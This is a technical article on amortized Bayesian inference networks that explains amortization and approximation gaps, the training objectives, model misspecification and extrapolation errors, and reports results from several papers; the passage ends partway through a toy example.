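# How Neural Networks Trained for Bayesian Inference Fail: The Amortization Gap and Errors Outside the Training Distribution

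## What an amortized posterior estimator is and what it is trained to do

An amortized posterior estimator is a neural network that takes an observation as input and returns an approximate Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities behind that observation. Researchers train the network once, then reuse it for every later observation with very little computation. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing an asset means writing off its initial cost over time. Here, the computation used for training is spread over the later observations. Every variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to compress and rebuild images and other data, has such a network as one of its two halves. Scientists in astrophysics, neuroscience and epidemiology also train these networks on simulator output to infer which parameter settings could have produced a real measurement.

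The network is fast, but on data like its training data, its posterior is usually a little less accurate than one computed from scratch. On data unlike its training data, the posterior can be badly wrong and still look confident. The size and kind of these errors depend on the training objective.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide to the field, use a thrown ball as their introductory example. Someone throws a ball with a fixed force at an unknown angle θ, and an observer measures the distance x. The prior, p(θ), describes what angles are plausible before anyone measures anything; in the example it is a bell curve restricted to the range from 0 to 90 degrees. The likelihood, p(x | θ), gives the probability of each distance for a given angle. It spreads over many distances because the tailwind varies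 and the measurement is noisy. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the probability of the distance x, averaged over all angles the prior allows. It does not depend on θ, so it only rescales the result.

For a measured distance of 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high lob both travel that far, while a throw at an angle in between goes too far. A single best estimate would hide this, which is one reason to want the whole distribution.

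Running the simulator at a chosen angle yields a sample from the likelihood. Computing p(x | θ) is harder, because it means adding up the contributions of every wind that could have carried the ball to x. A computer can do this sum for one wind variable, but not for the thousands of hidden random variables in many scientific simulators.

### Inference one observation at a time

The classical methods start from scratch for each new observation. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the possible parameter values. At each step it proposes a new θ, compares p(x | θ) p(θ) there with the value at the current θ, and moves or stays by a rule that guarantees the walk will, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference uses optimization instead. It takes a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the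 mean and spread until the result is as close to the posterior as the family permits. It is usually faster than MCMC, but its accuracy is limited if the family fits the posterior poorly. In their ordinary form, both methods need to evaluate the likelihood.

This becomes a problem when there are many observations. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives the example of NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, a satellite that records about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) cites a psychological analysis of more than a million data sets for which MCMC would have needed years of sampling. For networks that return point estimates, Zammit-Mangion and colleagues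 report a typical speedup of at least a hundredfold, after a few minutes to a few hours of training. In one application, the networks produced medians and 95% intervals for over 2,000 regions of the sea surface in three minutes on a single graphics processor.

### The inference network

An inference network maps an observation x to the numbers that specify a distribution q(θ | x). In the ball example, with a Gaussian q, it outputs a mean and a variance. With d unknown parameters, it outputs d means and d(d+1)/2 numbers for the covariance matrix.

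A property that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues call average optimality justifies training one function instead of running a separate optimization for each observation. If a rule gives the best possible q at every x, it also minimizes the average error over x, whatever the weights in the average, as long as every x gets some weight. Training on an average can therefore recover the rule that is best everywhere. But this argument assumes a perfectly flexible function. A real network has limited capacity and limited training data, so training trades accuracy at some observations for accuracy at others, and the weights matter a great deal. The amortization gap is the resulting loss of accuracy compared with fitting q separately to each observation.

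What error should the training average? Both common answers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(a ‖ b) = average of [log a − log b] over draws from a

The divergence KL(a ‖ b) is zero when a and b are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it averages over draws from a alone, so KL(q ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ q) lead to different training procedures with different requirements.

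### The variational route: KL(q ‖ p)

Here the draws come from the network's own output. The quantity to maximize is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = average of [log p(x, θ) − log q(θ | x)] over draws of θ from q(θ | x)

Writing the joint probability p(x, θ) as p(θ | x) p(x) and rearranging gives

log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(θ | x) ‖ p(θ | x))

For a fixed model, the left side does not depend on q, so any rise in the ELBO is an equal fall in the divergence from the posterior. The ELBO is called the evidence lower bound because statisticians call p(x) the evidence, and the ELBO can never exceed log p(x), since the divergence is never negative.

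The training program feeds an observation to the network, draws θ from the resulting q, evaluates the bracketed expression, and adjusts the network's weights to increase it. That expression contains p(x, θ) = p(x | θ) p(θ), so this method needs a likelihood that a computer can evaluate. In a variational autoencoder, θ is a short code for each image, and a second network, the decoder, supplies the likelihood by defining the probability of the image given the code. The inference network, here called the encoder, trains alongside the decoder, so the posterior it is learning to approximate keeps changing until training ends.

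An encoder of this kind normally learns from a finite set of real data. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) also studies training it with the same objective on observations that the model generates, which are unlimited in number. The paper treats the difference between the two approaches as a question of how well the encoder handles new inputs.

### The simulation route: KL(p ‖ q)

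Neural posterior estimation (NPE) does without the likelihood. Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, set out an early version. Draw a parameter from the prior, run the simulator at that value, store the pair (θ, x), and repeat. Then train the network to minimize

L = average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs

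so that it puts high density on the parameter that really produced each x. For the ball, Deistler and colleagues simulated 1,000 throws, trained a network on them, and read off posteriors for 13, 15 and 16 metres with one pass each.

It may seem odd that this works, since no posterior appears anywhere in the procedure. The explanation is that a pair made by drawing θ first and x second has the same distribution as a pair made the other way round, with x drawn from p(x) and θ from the posterior p(θ | x). Among simulated throws that landed near 13 metres, the angles already follow the posterior for 13 metres. In symbols, the loss splits into two parts:

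L = average over p(x) of KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x)) + average over p(x) of the entropy of p(θ | x)

The entropy term is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect reasoner, and no choice of weights changes it. Training can reduce the divergence, which reaches zero only when q equals the exact posterior. Papamakarios and Murray prove the result for an unlimited number of simulations, provided some setting of the weights can represent the posterior. In their proof, the equality holds only "almost everywhere" under the distribution that generated the training data.

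That distribution is p(x), the prior predictive distribution, which describes the data produced by drawing parameters from the prior and running the simulator. Where p(x) is zero, the divergence has zero weight in the average, so the objective does not constrain the network's output there. For example, if no simulated throw can reach 200 metres, two networks could return identical posteriors at every distance the simulator can produce, and reach the same minimal loss, but return very different posteriors for 200 metres. In a finite training run, the loss also does not constrain the output at distances that are possible but so rare that none of the 1,000 simulated throws came near them.

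Papamakarios and Murray use a toy problem to show how closely a network's accuracy depends on its training data. The unknown is the common mean of two overlapping bell curves, and the observation is x = 0. A network trained on 10,000 simulations from the full prior learned good posteriors for a wide range of x. They trained a second network on 1,000 simulations from parameter values near the plausible ones, which they had located with a preliminary search of 800 simulations. This network was accurate only near x = 0. They narrowed the training data deliberately, because they cared about one observation and wanted to save simulations.

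Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a low validation loss on held-out simulations only confirms good performance on data from the assumed simulator. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) warn in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* that accuracy and stability degrade once the real process departs from the training conditions. The error from evaluating a network on data outside those conditions is called extrapolation bias.

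### When the family cannot hold the posterior

If the chosen family contains the exact posterior, both routes have that posterior as their optimum. Otherwise, the standard result, summarized by Zammit-Mangion and colleagues, is that minimizing KL(q ‖ p) gives distributions that are too narrow and tend to settle on one peak of the posterior, while minimizing KL(p ‖ q) gives distributions that are too wide and cover all the peaks.

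If a network can only output a single Gaussian, variational training on the 13-metre throw example would tend to fit either the low throw or the high lob and ignore the other. NPE would match the posterior's overall mean and variance, which puts the centre of the Gaussian between the two peaks, at angles the measurement has nearly ruled out. Both errors result from the training objective and the family of distributions, not from too little training, so their direction can be predicted in advance.

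The wide answer is sometimes the better one to have. Ambrogioni, Berezutskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Forward Amortized Inference for Likelihood-Free Variational Marginalization*, prove that when q treats the parameters as independent of one another, the KL(p ‖ q) optimum still gives each parameter's own posterior exactly, and that the more usual KL(q ‖ p) lacks this property. (Terminology varies: *Reliable amortized variational inference with physics-based latent distribution correction* (2022) applies the word "variational" to training with KL(p ‖ q) as well.)

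Two components reduce the problem in practice. A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible transformations that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one, so q can have several peaks or long tails while its density stays easy to compute. A summary network compresses raw data, such as a long time series or a set of measurements of varying size, into a short, fixed-length vector that the inference network takes as input. The summary network is usually trained together with the inference network, and it too learns only from simulated data.

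### Coverage

Users can't compute the exact posterior for most simulators, so they check a weaker property, coverage, which is how often intervals of a stated probability contain the true parameter. They simulate many pairs of parameters θ and data, use the network to compute a 90% interval for each dataset, and count how many intervals contain the θ that generated the data. If the simulator is right, intervals from the exact posterior contain θ 90% of the time on average. A network whose intervals contain it only 70% of the time is overconfident.

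*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a widely used software library, describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient. A network that ignored the observation and always returned the prior would pass them, since 90% of the simulated parameters fall inside the prior's 90% interval. The checks also average over the prior predictive distribution, as the loss does, so they give no information about observations outside that distribution.

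### When the model is wrong

Under the usual definition, which Kelly and colleagues follow, a model is misspecified when no parameter value reproduces the true distribution of the data. For example, if the ball simulator allows only tailwinds but the real data were collected in a headwind, no angle will give the right spread of distances.

Schmitt and colleagues argue that amortized inference needs a broader definition of misspecification that compares the real data with the whole prior predictive distribution. Under this definition, a bad prior counts as misspecification even if the simulator is flawless. A bad prior can leave the network's training set with few or no examples resembling the real case, and more data at test time do not fix that, whereas with MCMC the effect of a poor prior often shrinks as data accumulate.

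A misspecified model still has a posterior. Under regularity conditions it concentrates, as data accumulate, on the pseudo-true parameter, the value whose model lies closest to the real process:

θ* = the θ that minimizes KL(real process ‖ model at θ)

The pseudo-true value brings the model as close as possible to the distribution of the data, but the fit may still be poor and the value may not be useful. Suppose a laboratory weighs an object 100 times to find its deviation θ from a nominal weight, in grams. The model has normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal prior for θ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true value of θ is 0.5, but one reading in ten comes from a faulty scale whose readings centre on 5. The readings then average about 0.95, which is also the pseudo-true value, and the exact posterior has a mean of about 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The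 true value is more than four posterior standard deviations below that mean. With ten thousand readings, the posterior would be narrower but still centred near 0.95. Kelly and colleagues note that KL divergence is especially sensitive to outliers, so the pseudo-true value may not be meaningful when the data are contaminated, and that exact Bayesian inference can lose its stated coverage when the model is wrong.

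### Two yardsticks

We call the exact posterior under the assumed model the nominal posterior, whether or not that model is correct. In the weighing example, the nominal posterior is 0.94 ± 0.10. A network that returned this would have done exactly what it was trained to do, but it would mislead the laboratory. An answer of 0.50 ± 0.10 would be more useful, even though it would fail as an approximation to Bayes' rule.

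Distance from the nominal posterior measures the network's error alone, while distance from the true parameter depends on both the network and the model. Papers often don't distinguish between the two, which does little harm when the simulator is correct. Papamakarios and Murray use the divergence from the exact posterior in a linear regression, where they can calculate it, and the log probability of the true parameters in a predator-prey model, where they cannot. Averaged over many simulated data sets, that log probability is the NPE loss with its sign reversed, so both measures rank networks in the same order. Under misspecification the two measures are no longer equivalent, and "error" or "robustness" in a paper's results can refer to either.

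Schmitt and colleagues mostly use the nominal posterior as their reference, comparing the network with an analytic solution or with MCMC on the same misspecified model. That is the right choice for isolating faults of amortization because, as Kühmichel and colleagues explain, an MCMC sampler that converges returns the assumed model's posterior by construction, however badly the model fits reality, whereas a network given unfamiliar data can deviate from that posterior. The network's output then reflects its training distribution and built-in tendencies, and may not correspond to a coherent Bayesian update.

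The network's output could differ from the nominal posterior in several ways. The departures could be unsystematic, changing direction whenever someone retrains the network from a new random start. They could be biased in a fixed way, as with the Gaussian that is always too wide, so that a user who knew the bias could correct for it. Or the network could rank hypotheses by some compact scoring rule other than prior times likelihood, one that predicts its outputs on new observations better than the nominal posterior does. Average error and coverage cannot distinguish these possibilities. Distinguishing them requires comparing retrained networks on the same unfamiliar inputs and, for a supposed scoring rule, writing the rule down in advance and testing it on observations that were not used to find it.

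## Measured gaps between amortized and per-instance variational inference

A variational autoencoder's decoder supplies a computable likelihood, so researchers can measure the error that amortization introduces. They can fit a distribution to one image's posterior from scratch and compare it with the encoder's output for that image. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) did this for three image datasets in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, and later work has largely adopted their vocabulary.

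### Splitting the error in two

Write L[q] for the evidence lower bound (ELBO) computed with a distribution q. Its shortfall from log p(x) equals KL(q ‖ posterior), and Cremer and colleagues call this the inference gap. Now let q\* be the member of the chosen family that has the highest ELBO for this one observation. Adding and subtracting L[q\*] gives

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q])

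The first bracket is the approximation gap, KL(q\* ‖ posterior), which remains even with the best fit the family allows. The second is the amortization gap, KL(q ‖ posterior) − KL(q\* ‖ posterior), which is the increase in divergence from using the network's output q instead of q\*. Neither gap can be negative, because KL divergence is never negative and no member of the family has a lower divergence from the posterior than q\*.

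Suppose the posterior over two unknowns is Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the variational family allows only independent Gaussians. The best member of the family has the right means and standard deviations of about 0.44, which leaves an approximation gap of 0.83 nats. If the encoder outputs those standard deviations but puts one mean 0.5 too high, it adds an amortization gap of 0.66 nats. A better encoder could remove only the amortization gap. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends a richer family to reduce the approximation gap and better optimization for each data point to reduce the amortization gap.

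### Measurements on three image collections

The main encoders in the 2018 experiments output a factorized Gaussian, which has a mean and a variance for each of 50 code dimensions and no correlations between them. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) contain 28 × 28 greyscale images, and CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour photographs. Cremer and colleagues used versions in which every pixel value is 0 or 1. Their version of CIFAR-10 is called 3-bit CIFAR because each pixel has one bit for each of its three colour channels.

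They computed the encoder's own ELBO by averaging over 5,000 draws from its output. For L[q\*], they started a new Gaussian at the prior for each image and adjusted its mean and variance by gradient ascent. They checked progress every 100 steps and stopped after ten checks in a row without improvement. Because this is slow, they used only 1,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR.

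The hardest quantity is log p(x). In principle one could draw codes θ from the prior and average p(x | θ), but almost every random code gives the image a negligible probability. Annealed importance sampling (AIS) gets from the prior to the posterior in small steps, through intermediate distributions proportional to

p(θ) p(x | θ)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1

Each chain starts with a draw from the prior, makes a short Markov chain move at every value of β, and multiplies the density ratios between successive distributions. The average of these products estimates p(x), and its logarithm is, on average, a lower bound on log p(x). Cremer and colleagues ran 100 chains through 10,000 intermediate distributions. They computed a second lower bound from weighted draws from q and kept the higher of the two.

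Both estimates of log p(x) are lower bounds, so the measured approximation gap may be too small. The amortization gap is calculated without log p(x), but stopping the per-image optimization early would shrink it, so the reported figures are, if anything, too low. On images generated by the model, where an upper bound is also available, the upper and lower bounds on log p(x) differed by less than 0.1 nat for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and by less than 1 nat for 3-bit CIFAR.

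| Nats per training image | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3-bit CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated log p(x) | −89.80 | −97.47 | −816.9 |
| ELBO, best Gaussian for each image | −91.23 | −100.53 | −831.65 |
| ELBO, encoder's Gaussian | −92.57 | −104.75 | −869.12 |
| Approximation gap | 1.43 | 3.06 | 14.75 |
| Amortization gap | 1.34 | 4.22 | 37.47 |

The total gap on MNIST, 2.77 nats, means that at a typical draw from the encoder's output distribution, that distribution's density is about 16 times the exact posterior's, which is a modest error over 50 dimensions. Amortization accounts for 48% of the total gap on MNIST, 58% on Fashion-MNIST and 72% on CIFAR. Even per binary pixel value, which adjusts for CIFAR's larger images, the amortization gap on CIFAR is about seven times as large as on MNIST. However, the CIFAR figures come from only 100 images and were measured with a different, convolutional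 encoder.

A second set of models used a more flexible family, built from a normalizing flow with auxiliary variables. The approximation gap was 1.60 nats on CIFAR and 1.69 on Fashion-MNIST, while the amortization gap was 42.12 and 4.66. On these two datasets, the more flexible family removed most of the approximation gap but left the amortization gap slightly larger than before. On MNIST it changed almost nothing in either gap.

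### The decoder adapts to its encoder

A factorized Gaussian can come within 1.43 nats of the posterior for a handwritten digit, partly because the decoder trains together with the encoder, and the ELBO is higher for decoders whose posteriors the encoder's family can match. Cremer and colleagues tested this by fitting the best factorized Gaussian to the posteriors of decoders trained with the flexible family. By their bounds, that Gaussian was 24.6 nats from the posterior on MNIST and 35.1 nats on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.43 and 3.06 for decoders trained with a Gaussian encoder.

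Larger decoders adapted better. On MNIST, the approximation gap fell from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four. The main models were trained with a gradually increasing weight on the entropy of q, which lets the posteriors take more complicated shapes early in training. Without that schedule, even the decoder trained with the flexible family had posteriors only 2.73 nats from the best Gaussian on MNIST.

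The small approximation gaps in the table therefore result partly from joint training. In neural posterior estimation, the scientific simulator stays fixed while the network learns to invert it, so there is no reason to expect the same proportions.

### Encoder capacity and held-out images

Cremer and colleagues trained an autoencoder on MNIST, then kept its decoder and trained new encoders for it to study the encoder with the posterior held fixed. Each new encoder was a linear map from pixels to outputs, with no hidden layers. With a factorized Gaussian, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was 1.91. Adding a flow to the same linear encoder reduced the gaps to 12.86 and 0.43. The total gap fell by 31.8 nats, 30.4 of which came from the amortization gap.

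The parameters of a flow act partly as extra layers of the encoder. Reported improvements from adding a flow may therefore come from a more capable inference network, even where a Gaussian would have fitted the posteriors well enough.

With a factorized Gaussian, widening the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units also reduced the amortization gap on the training images, from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The decoders also differed, so this comparison isolates the encoder's effect less well than the one with the linear encoders. On Fashion-MNIST, the approximation gap rose from 3.06 to 3.65.

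These figures all come from images the encoder was trained on. In a separate experiment on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images, Cremer and colleagues tracked the gaps on small samples of training and validation images throughout training. The approximation gap was about the same on both, so the variational family fit the held-out posteriors about as well as the training ones. But the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model. A model with an enlarged encoder and a model with a flow ended with similar values of log p(x) on validation images, but the ELBO was clearly lower for the one with the enlarged encoder, because that encoder had overfitted to its training images and did worse inference on new ones.

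Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, drew a stronger conclusion. They argue that an over-expressive encoder makes both halves of the autoencoder generalize worse, and that one should restrict the encoder on purpose. One of their methods adds Gaussian noise to the encoder's input during training while leaving the target posterior unchanged. They prove that, with unlimited capacity, the best encoder under this scheme returns the distribution q that minimizes

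Σᵢ wᵢ(x) KL(q ‖ posterior of training image i)

where the weights wᵢ(x) are largest for the training images closest to x. More noise spreads the weights more evenly, until every image gets the same answer. An encoder smoothed in this way therefore has a predictable error, since it pulls each image's posterior towards those of similar training images.

They tested the method on data sets small enough for overfitting to be a problem. The best-performing version mixed clean and noisy inputs equally. On test images, it reduced the total inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. The estimated test log-likelihood improved on all three, by 0.47 to 1.01 nats. But each encoder was trained with its own decoder,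 and the noise also favours decoders whose posteriors vary smoothly from image to image, so the smaller gaps could come from posteriors that are easier to approximate as well as from better inference.

Both papers report that the encoder overfits, and a larger encoder can shrink the gap on training images while widening it on new ones. The papers differ mainly in their remedies. Cremer and colleagues recommend flexible variational families over bigger encoders when fast inference on new data matters, and point out that encoder overfitting does no harm when the user can fit each new image separately. Shu and colleagues recommend smoothing the encoder. The overfitting depends on a finite training set. A network that trains on fresh simulations can't memorize individual observations in the same way, so there is less reason to restrict its capacity.

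### Refining the output for each observation

A compromise is to start from the encoder's output and refine it by gradient ascent on the ELBO for each observation. *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data* (Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman, 2017) used this method during training, updating the decoder with the refined distribution and the encoder with its unrefined output. In its experiments, refinement helped more on sparse data, such as word counts in documents, than on binarized MNIST. This is consistent with the small amortization gap that Cremer and colleagues measured on MNIST.

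Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018) objected in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* that this trains the encoder for the wrong objective. If refinement will follow, the encoder should produce a good starting point, which isn't necessarily the best final answer. Their method runs K refinement steps, computes the ELBO at the end, and differentiates through all the steps to update both networks.

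The cleanest test of the semi-amortized method used synthetic sequences from a known generator, so the exact posterior was the same for every method. The average negative log-likelihood was about 19.63 nats. An ordinary encoder gave an upper bound of 21.77, and 20 gradient steps from a random start gave a worse bound of 22.33. The semi-amortized method, also with 20 steps, reached 20.13, removing about three quarters of the encoder's 2.14-nat excess. That excess includes any approximation gap left by the Gaussian family.

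When the decoder is trained jointly with the inference procedure, the main benefit of per-instance refinement can be that training produces a different decoder. Variational autoencoders for text are prone to posterior collapse, in which the approximate posterior becomes identical to the prior and the decoder makes no use of the latent code. On a corpus of Yahoo questions and answers, the ordinary autoencoder collapsed, with a divergence between approximate posterior and prior of 0.01 nats and a negative ELBO of 330.2. The semi-amortized version did use the code, with a divergence of 7.19 nats and a lower negative ELBO of 327.5. A plain language model without a latent code scored 329.1.

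Kim and colleagues tested whether refinement at test time alone would let the ordinary model match the semi-amortized one. Forty steps of per-instance optimization improved the ordinary model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error per word) only from 62.7 to 62.3, while the semi-amortized model reached 60.4. The ordinary decoder had already learned to do without the code, and better inference at test time couldn't make the decoder use it.

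On OMNIGLOT images the gain was smaller, from 90.43 to 90.05 nats, and the scheme of Krishnan and colleagues achieved most of it, reaching 90.19. Even 80 refinement steps from a random starting point reached only 90.27, so the encoder's first guess saved a good deal of computation. The drawback is that every training step has to backpropagate through the decoder several times. The method also needed limits on gradient size. Without them, the model relied too heavily on refinement, and the encoder's first guesses became poor.

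### When the gap can vanish

*Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) shows that whether a large enough encoder can close the amortization gap depends on the statistical model, because the function the encoder would have to approximate may not exist. A standard theorem, which Shreshtth and colleagues restate, says that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, but it doesn't help when there is no such function to approximate.

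In this setting, each observation xₙ has its own hidden variable zₙ, and all observations share a global parameter θ. Per-instance inference fits a separate distribution to each zₙ, with optimal settings νₙ\*. To match these settings, an amortized method needs one function f with f(xₙ) = νₙ\* for every n. If two observations are equal but their optimal settings differ, no such function exists, however large the network.

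Margossian and Blei prove that the function exists in general only for what they call simple hierarchical models, which factorize as

p(θ) × the product over n of p(zₙ | θ) p(xₙ | zₙ, θ)

In these models, the rest of the data affects every zₙ in the same way, through θ, and only xₙ distinguishes one hidden variable from another. In one example, the optimal mean for zₙ is a constant times (xₙ − x̄), where x̄ is the average of all the observations. A linear function of xₙ with a fixed intercept gives this mean, so three parameters (a slope, an intercept and a common variance) close the amortization gap for any number of observations.

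Variational autoencoders belong to this class, but hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends on the one before it, do not. Every observation affects each hidden state differently, and Margossian and Blei show that for some of these models, no function of only part of the data gives the optimal settings. The same reasoning applies to Gaussian processes. In some time series, a slightly larger input is enough to close the gap. When each hidden variable depended on the previous observation, a network that took both xₙ₋₁ and xₙ closed the gap with four units per hidden layer, while one that took only xₙ failed even with twenty.

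The gaps measured in 2018 therefore weren't inevitable for an autoencoder. Margossian and Blei fitted an autoencoder to 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and an encoder with 64 units in each hidden layer reached the same ELBO as per-instance inference. Cremer and colleagues found a gap of 4.22 nats with a wider encoder, but the two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Cremer and colleagues used a different likelihood, held a trained decoder fixed, and ran the optimization for each image to convergence. In Margossian and Blei's experiment, each method learned its own distribution over the decoder's weights, and neither was guaranteed to have converged.

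The theorem also doesn't specify how large the encoder must be, and it applies only to the data used for fitting. In a nonlinear example with 10,000 simulated observations, some amortized runs failed to converge within 20,000 iterations, depending on the random seed. Per-instance inference was less sensitive to its starting point. As an informal check, Margossian and Blei suggest running a few steps of per-instance optimization after the encoder has converged. If the ELBO rises, the encoder may be too limited, although in hard problems the improvement may take too long to appear.

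### A 2026 measurement beyond the training sizes

The 2018 measurements are outdated as a guide to what current networks can do. They come from encoders with a few hundred units per layer, each of which worked with a single decoder. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained one network, AFIN, with 4.55 million parameters to handle many statistical models. AFIN takes as input a description of the prior and of each likelihood term, together with the observed values. It encodes each term separately, combines information across terms through attention layers, sums the results, and converts the sum into the mean and precision matrix (the inverse covariance) of a Gaussian posterior.

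AFIN trains on simulated pairs with the KL(p ‖ q) objective of neural posterior estimation. The models it trained on had up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations. Training took less than 24 hours on one GPU and used each simulated task only once.

Ko and Domke measure distances from reference posteriors, so their results can't be compared in nats with the earlier figures. Their closest tests to a pure measurement of amortization error are 18 tasks within the training sizes whose exact posteriors are Gaussian and known in closed form. The only approximation error on these tasks comes from a restriction on the precision matrices that AFIN can output. Its covariance matrices were off by 7.3% on average, and its 90% intervals contained the true values 92% of the time. The network's error on these familiar problems was visible but unlikely to mislead a user.

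For problems larger than the training sizes, Ko and Domke compared AFIN with two per-instance methods. Full-rank variational inference fits a Gaussian with arbitrary correlations to each task, here with 10,000 optimization steps at the best of seven learning rates. NUTS, the No-U-Turn Sampler, is a widely used form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, here with 50,000 draws after 1,000 warm-up steps. They also corrected AFIN's output by importance sampling. This takes 50,000 draws from AFIN's Gaussian, weights each by prior times likelihood divided by the Gaussian's density, and normalizes the weights. (The weights can also serve as a warning sign, which is a matter for the section on detection.)

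The table gives average errors over six runs for each kind of extrapolation. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares two distributions along many random directions. The mean error is the Euclidean distance between posterior means, and the covariance error is the corresponding distance between covariance matrices.

| | AFIN | AFIN + importance sampling | Full-rank variational inference | NUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
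| **More unknowns (24 or 32)** | | | | |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| Mean error | 0.134 | 0.068 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| Covariance error | 0.234 | 0.323 | 0.384 | 0.131 |
| Seconds per task | 0.02 | 0.24 | 27 | 308 |
| **More observations (400 or 512)** | | | | |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0.027 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Mean error | 0.080 | 0.0019 | 0.0060 | 0.0025 |
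| Covariance error | 0.0058 | 0.0012 | 0.0029 | 0.0022 |
| Seconds per task | 0.02 | 0.25 | 32 | 95 |
| **More of both** | | | | |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0.040 | 0.0039 | 0.0041 | 0.0052 |
| Mean error | 0.205 | 0.0098 | 0.0143 | 0.0110 |
| Covariance error | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Seconds per task | 0.10 | 0.45 | 100 | 157 |

The results for more observations show the error from amortization most clearly. Full-rank variational inference did as well as NUTS on the Wasserstein distance, so a Gaussian can fit these posteriors almost perfectly. AFIN also outputs a Gaussian, but its distance was about eleven times as large, so nearly all of that distance must come from the network. Importance sampling cut AFIN's distance by a factor of about 20 and the mean error by a factor of about 40, in a quarter of a second.

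The correction worked much less well when the number of unknowns grew without a corresponding increase in data. It halved the mean error but increased the average covariance error, and NUTS was the most accurate on all three measures. These tasks had between two and about five observations per unknown, compared with twelve or more when the data grew along with the unknowns. With so little data, the posteriors are probably wider and less Gaussian, and in 24 or 32 dimensions a few draws can then have most of the weight. The per-instance Gaussian fit also did poorly here, so the errors are not all due to amortization. Its distance of 0.042 had a standard deviation of 0.040 over the six runs, which is too much variation to rank it against AFIN's 0.031.

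All methods in this test ran on a GPU, although Ko and Domke had found in preliminary trials that variational inference and a faster version of NUTS ran better on a CPU core, so the times of 27 to 308 seconds probably overstate AFIN's speed advantage. Importance sampling needs a likelihood that a computer can evaluate, so users of a simulator without one can't make the same correction.

Ko and Domke also tested networks on new combinations of familiar priors and likelihoods. They trained some networks on all 16 pairings of four priors with four likelihoods, and others on only 12 pairings that still included every prior and likelihood. On the four omitted pairings, the average mean error was 0.072 for the networks trained on 12 pairings and 0.052 for those trained on all 16. The networks trained on 12 had learned something that carried over to new combinations, but their error was more than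 a third higher.

Intervals can be overconfident even when the measured distances are small. In a separate calibration study, AFIN's 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time within the training sizes and about 91% of the time with 320 to 400 observations. Coverage fell to 57% with 384 to 1,024 observations and to 74% with 24 to 64 unknowns. A plausible explanation for the drop to 57% is that posteriors narrow as data accumulate while the network's error in the mean does not shrink at the same rate, so an error that is small in absolute terms can exceed the width of the whole interval.

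## Why low training loss does not constrain the network on unfamiliar data

When observations are further from the training data than AFIN's larger problems, a network's error can be almost any size, and the training loss does not reveal it. A model with one unknown and one reading shows why using only simple arithmetic.

### A network that clips its mean

A sensor returns one reading x of an unknown θ. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reading is normal around θ, also with variance 1:

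θ ~ N(0, 1) and x | θ ~ N(θ, 1)

For a reading x, Bayes' rule gives the posterior N(x/2, 1/2). Its mean is half the reading, and its variance is the same for every reading. Simulated readings follow the prior predictive distribution, N(0, 2), so their standard deviation is about 1.41.

Suppose a network trained by neural posterior estimation (NPE) gets the variance right but clips its mean to the range −2 to 2, as a saturating output unit might. It is exact for readings between −4 and 4. For two normal distributions with variance 1/2, the KL divergence equals the squared difference between their means, so beyond that range the error is

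KL = (|x|/2 − 2)²

Only 0.47% of simulated readings exceed 4 in absolute value, and most of those exceed it only slightly. The average error over the training distribution is about 0.0004 nats.

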